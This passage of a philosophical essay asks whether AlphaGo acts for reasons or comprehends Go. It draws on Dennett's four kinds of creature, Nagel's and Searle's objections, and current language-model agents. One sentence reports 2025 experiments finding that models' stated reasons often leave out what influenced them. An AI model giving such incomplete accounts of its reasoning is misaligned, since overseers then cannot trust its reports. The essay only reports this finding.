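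The rules are also only part of what AlphaGo needs to predict a game. They determine which stones come off the board, but not how White will reply. To predict replies, the search relies on the policy and value networks, which learned from games. So the search's model is partly supplied and partly learned. It includes nothing specific to Lee Sedol, since the search chooses White's replies the same way as Black's.

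A better reason to say that the rules aren't AlphaGo's own is that AlphaGo can't find out that they are wrong. If the players agreed before a game that captured stones should stay on the board, a child might forget once or twice and then adapt. AlphaGo would go on removing them in its search. MuZero, which learned its model from experience, could in principle adapt with more training. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) cites MuZero in its discussion of robust agency in machines. The paper connects intentional agency with planning, memory and learning, and reflective agency with introspection and awareness of one's own situation. Learning a model helps with intentional agency, but it wouldn't let MuZero ask whether its model was any good.

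Forward search by itself may also be too weak a condition for acting for reasons. A beginner can write a program that plays noughts and crosses by searching every possible continuation, and it would be strange to say that this program acts for reasons while a habitual but experienced rat doesn't. Butlin can exclude the program because his claim concerns reinforcement-learning systems and the program learned nothing. This gives the intuitive answer, but the program rejects a losing square because of what its opponent would do next, just as AlphaGo rejected A, and it isn't obvious why this should count as a reason only in a system that has learned.

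### Dennett's four kinds of creature

Dennett would resist the question of where reasons begin. In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), he sorted creatures by how they come to do the right thing, and named the kinds after Charles Darwin, the psychologist B. F. Skinner, the philosopher Karl Popper, and the psychologist Richard Gregory, who studied how tools add to our intelligence.

| Kind | How it comes to do the right thing | What a mistake costs | Example |
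|---|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | inherits behaviour that selection has tested | often its life | a cuckoo chick pushing out eggs |
| Skinnerian | tries things and repeats what brings a reward | perhaps its life, if the first try goes badly | a bird learning to peck at red pellets |
| Popperian | tests possible actions inside itself first | usually just a rejected plan | a rat that presses a lever only while it wants the food |
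| Gregorian | also uses tools for thinking that others have made, especially words | often nothing, because others have already made the mistake | a student applying a Go proverb |

Popper said that testing ideas in advance "permits our hypotheses to die in our stead". In Dennett's classification, each kind of creature keeps the abilities of the kinds before it, and he didn't think the boundaries between them were sharp. A person, for example, blinks like a Darwinian creature and picks up habits like a Skinnerian one.

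AlphaGo's self-play was Skinnerian, since it made moves more probable if they had accompanied wins. Its search is an unusually good example of a Popperian process, because it rejects thousands of bad moves before playing one. But AlphaGo's world is tiny and has exact rules, while a real Popperian animal has to test its plans against a rough idea of a messy environment.

AlphaGo isn't a Gregorian creature, although it benefited from them. It absorbed their standard openings only as habits of play. It can't learn a proverb, test it on a new problem and decide that it's misleading. It also can't take notes or ask a stronger player for advice.

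A frog may not even be Popperian. Dennett told Carroll that a frog meets opportunities all day and survives if it handles them well, but doesn't know it has them. He warned against what he called the Beatrix Potter syndrome, our habit of crediting a clever animal with our own understanding of what it is doing. AlphaGo is somewhere between the frog and us. It compares its options, which the frog perhaps never does, but it can't think about having options. For example, it couldn't wonder whether it had been considering the wrong sort of move.

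### Comprehension in degrees

Dennett holds that comprehension consists of competences, rather than being a separate ingredient that explains why some creatures are competent. In a 2017 book, he wrote that all comprehension comes from "uncomprehending competences compounded over time" (quoted in The New York Review of Books). The Economist's *How humans became intelligent*, a review of the same book, lists competences that words gave us, including communicating, representing things explicitly, reflecting, and questioning and monitoring ourselves.

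Dennett liked to ask whether a small child who says "Daddy is a doctor" understands what she has said. She may know that he looks after sick people but not that he had to pass exams. She may think that a doctor can't also be a patient. No single fact about doctors would take her from not understanding to understanding. He would say that she *sort of* understands, and then ask what she can do with the word.

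We can ask the same about Go:

| | Beginner after a week | AlphaGo | Professional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds strong moves in new positions | no | yes | yes |
| Drops a move after finding a good reply to it | sometimes | yes | yes |
| Can say what a stone is for | sometimes | no | usually |
| Can use a sentence of advice in the next game | yes | no | yes |
| Can adapt when the players change a rule | yes, at her own level | only in part, if at all | yes |

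The professional understands Go better than either of the others, but we can't tell from the table whether AlphaGo understands it better than the beginner. AlphaGo is far better at choosing moves, while the beginner is better at almost everything else we associate with understanding. So comprehension may come in degrees without forming a single scale. Hurley made a similar point about animal rationality, which she thought we should break up into specific capacities.

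This makes Dennett's view more informative in particular cases, but it also exposes a weakness. If comprehension is made of competences, we want to know which ones and in what combination, and "enough of them" isn't much of an answer. How much AlphaGo comprehends depends on the definition we choose. If comprehending a reason means being able to explain it, AlphaGo comprehends nothing. If it means representing a consideration and choosing because of it, AlphaGo comprehends a little. If it means being able to use the reason in other situations, the answer depends on how different those situations are. Dennett thought a general definition would be arbitrary, and he may be right, but without one, the claim that AlphaGo has competence without comprehension is less clear than it sounds.

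### What Dennett thought machines lacked

According to The Economist, Dennett doubted in 2017 that computers would soon develop genuine comprehension, because they lacked the autonomy and social practices that had nurtured it in people. He was more worried that people would overestimate how much their machines understood and give them authority they weren't fit for. AlphaGo lacked both autonomy and social practices. Between games it did only what people had told it to do, and it couldn't join professionals' discussions of its moves.

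Newer systems have partly met the condition of autonomy. Companies now offer agents built on language models that can work on a task for hours, choose the intermediate steps and change their plans when something fails. They have much more freedom than AlphaGo had in how they pursue a goal. But people normally set the task, pay for the electricity and repair the machines. If autonomy in Dennett's sense includes looking after oneself, as his remarks about agents suggest, these systems are still far from having it.

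Language models also take part in some of the relevant social practices. They learn from enormous numbers of human arguments and explanations, and in conversation they can defend a claim, answer an objection or admit a mistake. A Go-playing program could do none of this. In Brandom's terms, language models make what look like moves in the game of giving and asking for reasons. It is less clear that anyone can keep track of their commitments and rely on what they say. The reasons that models state often leave out what influenced them, at least in experiments on models from 2025, and a model may start its next conversation with no memory of what it committed itself to in the last one.

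So both conditions are now at least partly met. This doesn't show that the systems comprehend what they say, because Dennett never claimed that autonomy and social practices were sufficient for comprehension. Human comprehension developed under those conditions, but a machine might acquire the same competences another way.

### Does this leave out understanding itself?

In his review of Dennett's book in The New York Review of Books, the philosopher Thomas Nagel accepts much of what Dennett says about competence without comprehension. His main complaint is about consciousness. When he looks at the American flag, he is aware of red stripes in his visual field, and he thinks no description of his brain or behaviour fully captures this experience. Dennett holds that the experience is a "user-illusion", like the folder icon on a computer screen, which represents something complicated in an easy-to-use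 form. Nagel thinks this view denies the obvious to save a theory.

Nagel's complaint can be extended to understanding. When a chess player sees that a knight sacrifice leads to mate, there is something it is like for her to see it. If that experience is part of understanding, adding up competences will never produce understanding, and AlphaGo's search is no closer to it than a pocket calculator's arithmetic.

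Searle attacked the idea that competence is enough for understanding more directly in 1980. He imagined himself locked in a room with an English rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and by following the rules he passes back answers as good as a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program can't be enough for understanding, since a computer does nothing more than follow such rules.

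Many critics answer that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the whole system might understand Chinese even if he doesn't. No single neuron in a Chinese speaker's head understands Chinese either. Searle replied that he could memorise the rulebook and do everything in his head, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Dennett thought the example works by making us picture something far too simple. A program that could hold such a conversation would need vast knowledge of the world and many ways of checking its own answers, and picturing a man with slips of paper doesn't help us imagine that.

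The size of the published policy network helps to show what he meant. Computing one set of move probabilities takes about 1.4 billion multiplications. A man in a Go room who did one multiplication every second, without sleeping, would need about 44 years to get a suggestion for a single position. It isn't surprising that we can't find any grasp of Go in what he is doing at a given moment. Searle could answer that the slowness doesn't matter, since 44 years of meaningless steps are still meaningless. But that assumes that understanding can't be made of steps that don't involve any, which Dennett denies.

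Dennett would respond to the appeal to experience by asking what experience contributes. The feeling of understanding is a poor guide to whether one understands. In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, then to explain in writing how the devices work. Their ratings fell after they tried. When we conclude that they hadn't understood the devices as well as they felt they had, we treat the explanation as a better test than the feeling, and explaining is something that people do.

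This shows that people can feel they understand something without understanding it, but not that a being with no experience at all could understand. Nagel could accept the experiment and still say that the people who did explain the zip understood it in a way that involves being conscious. Nothing in AlphaGo's play could settle whether he is right. But his objection is about what it takes to understand a reason, so someone who agrees with him can still hold that AlphaGo was pursuing a win, unless she also has an argument that pursuing an outcome requires being conscious of it.
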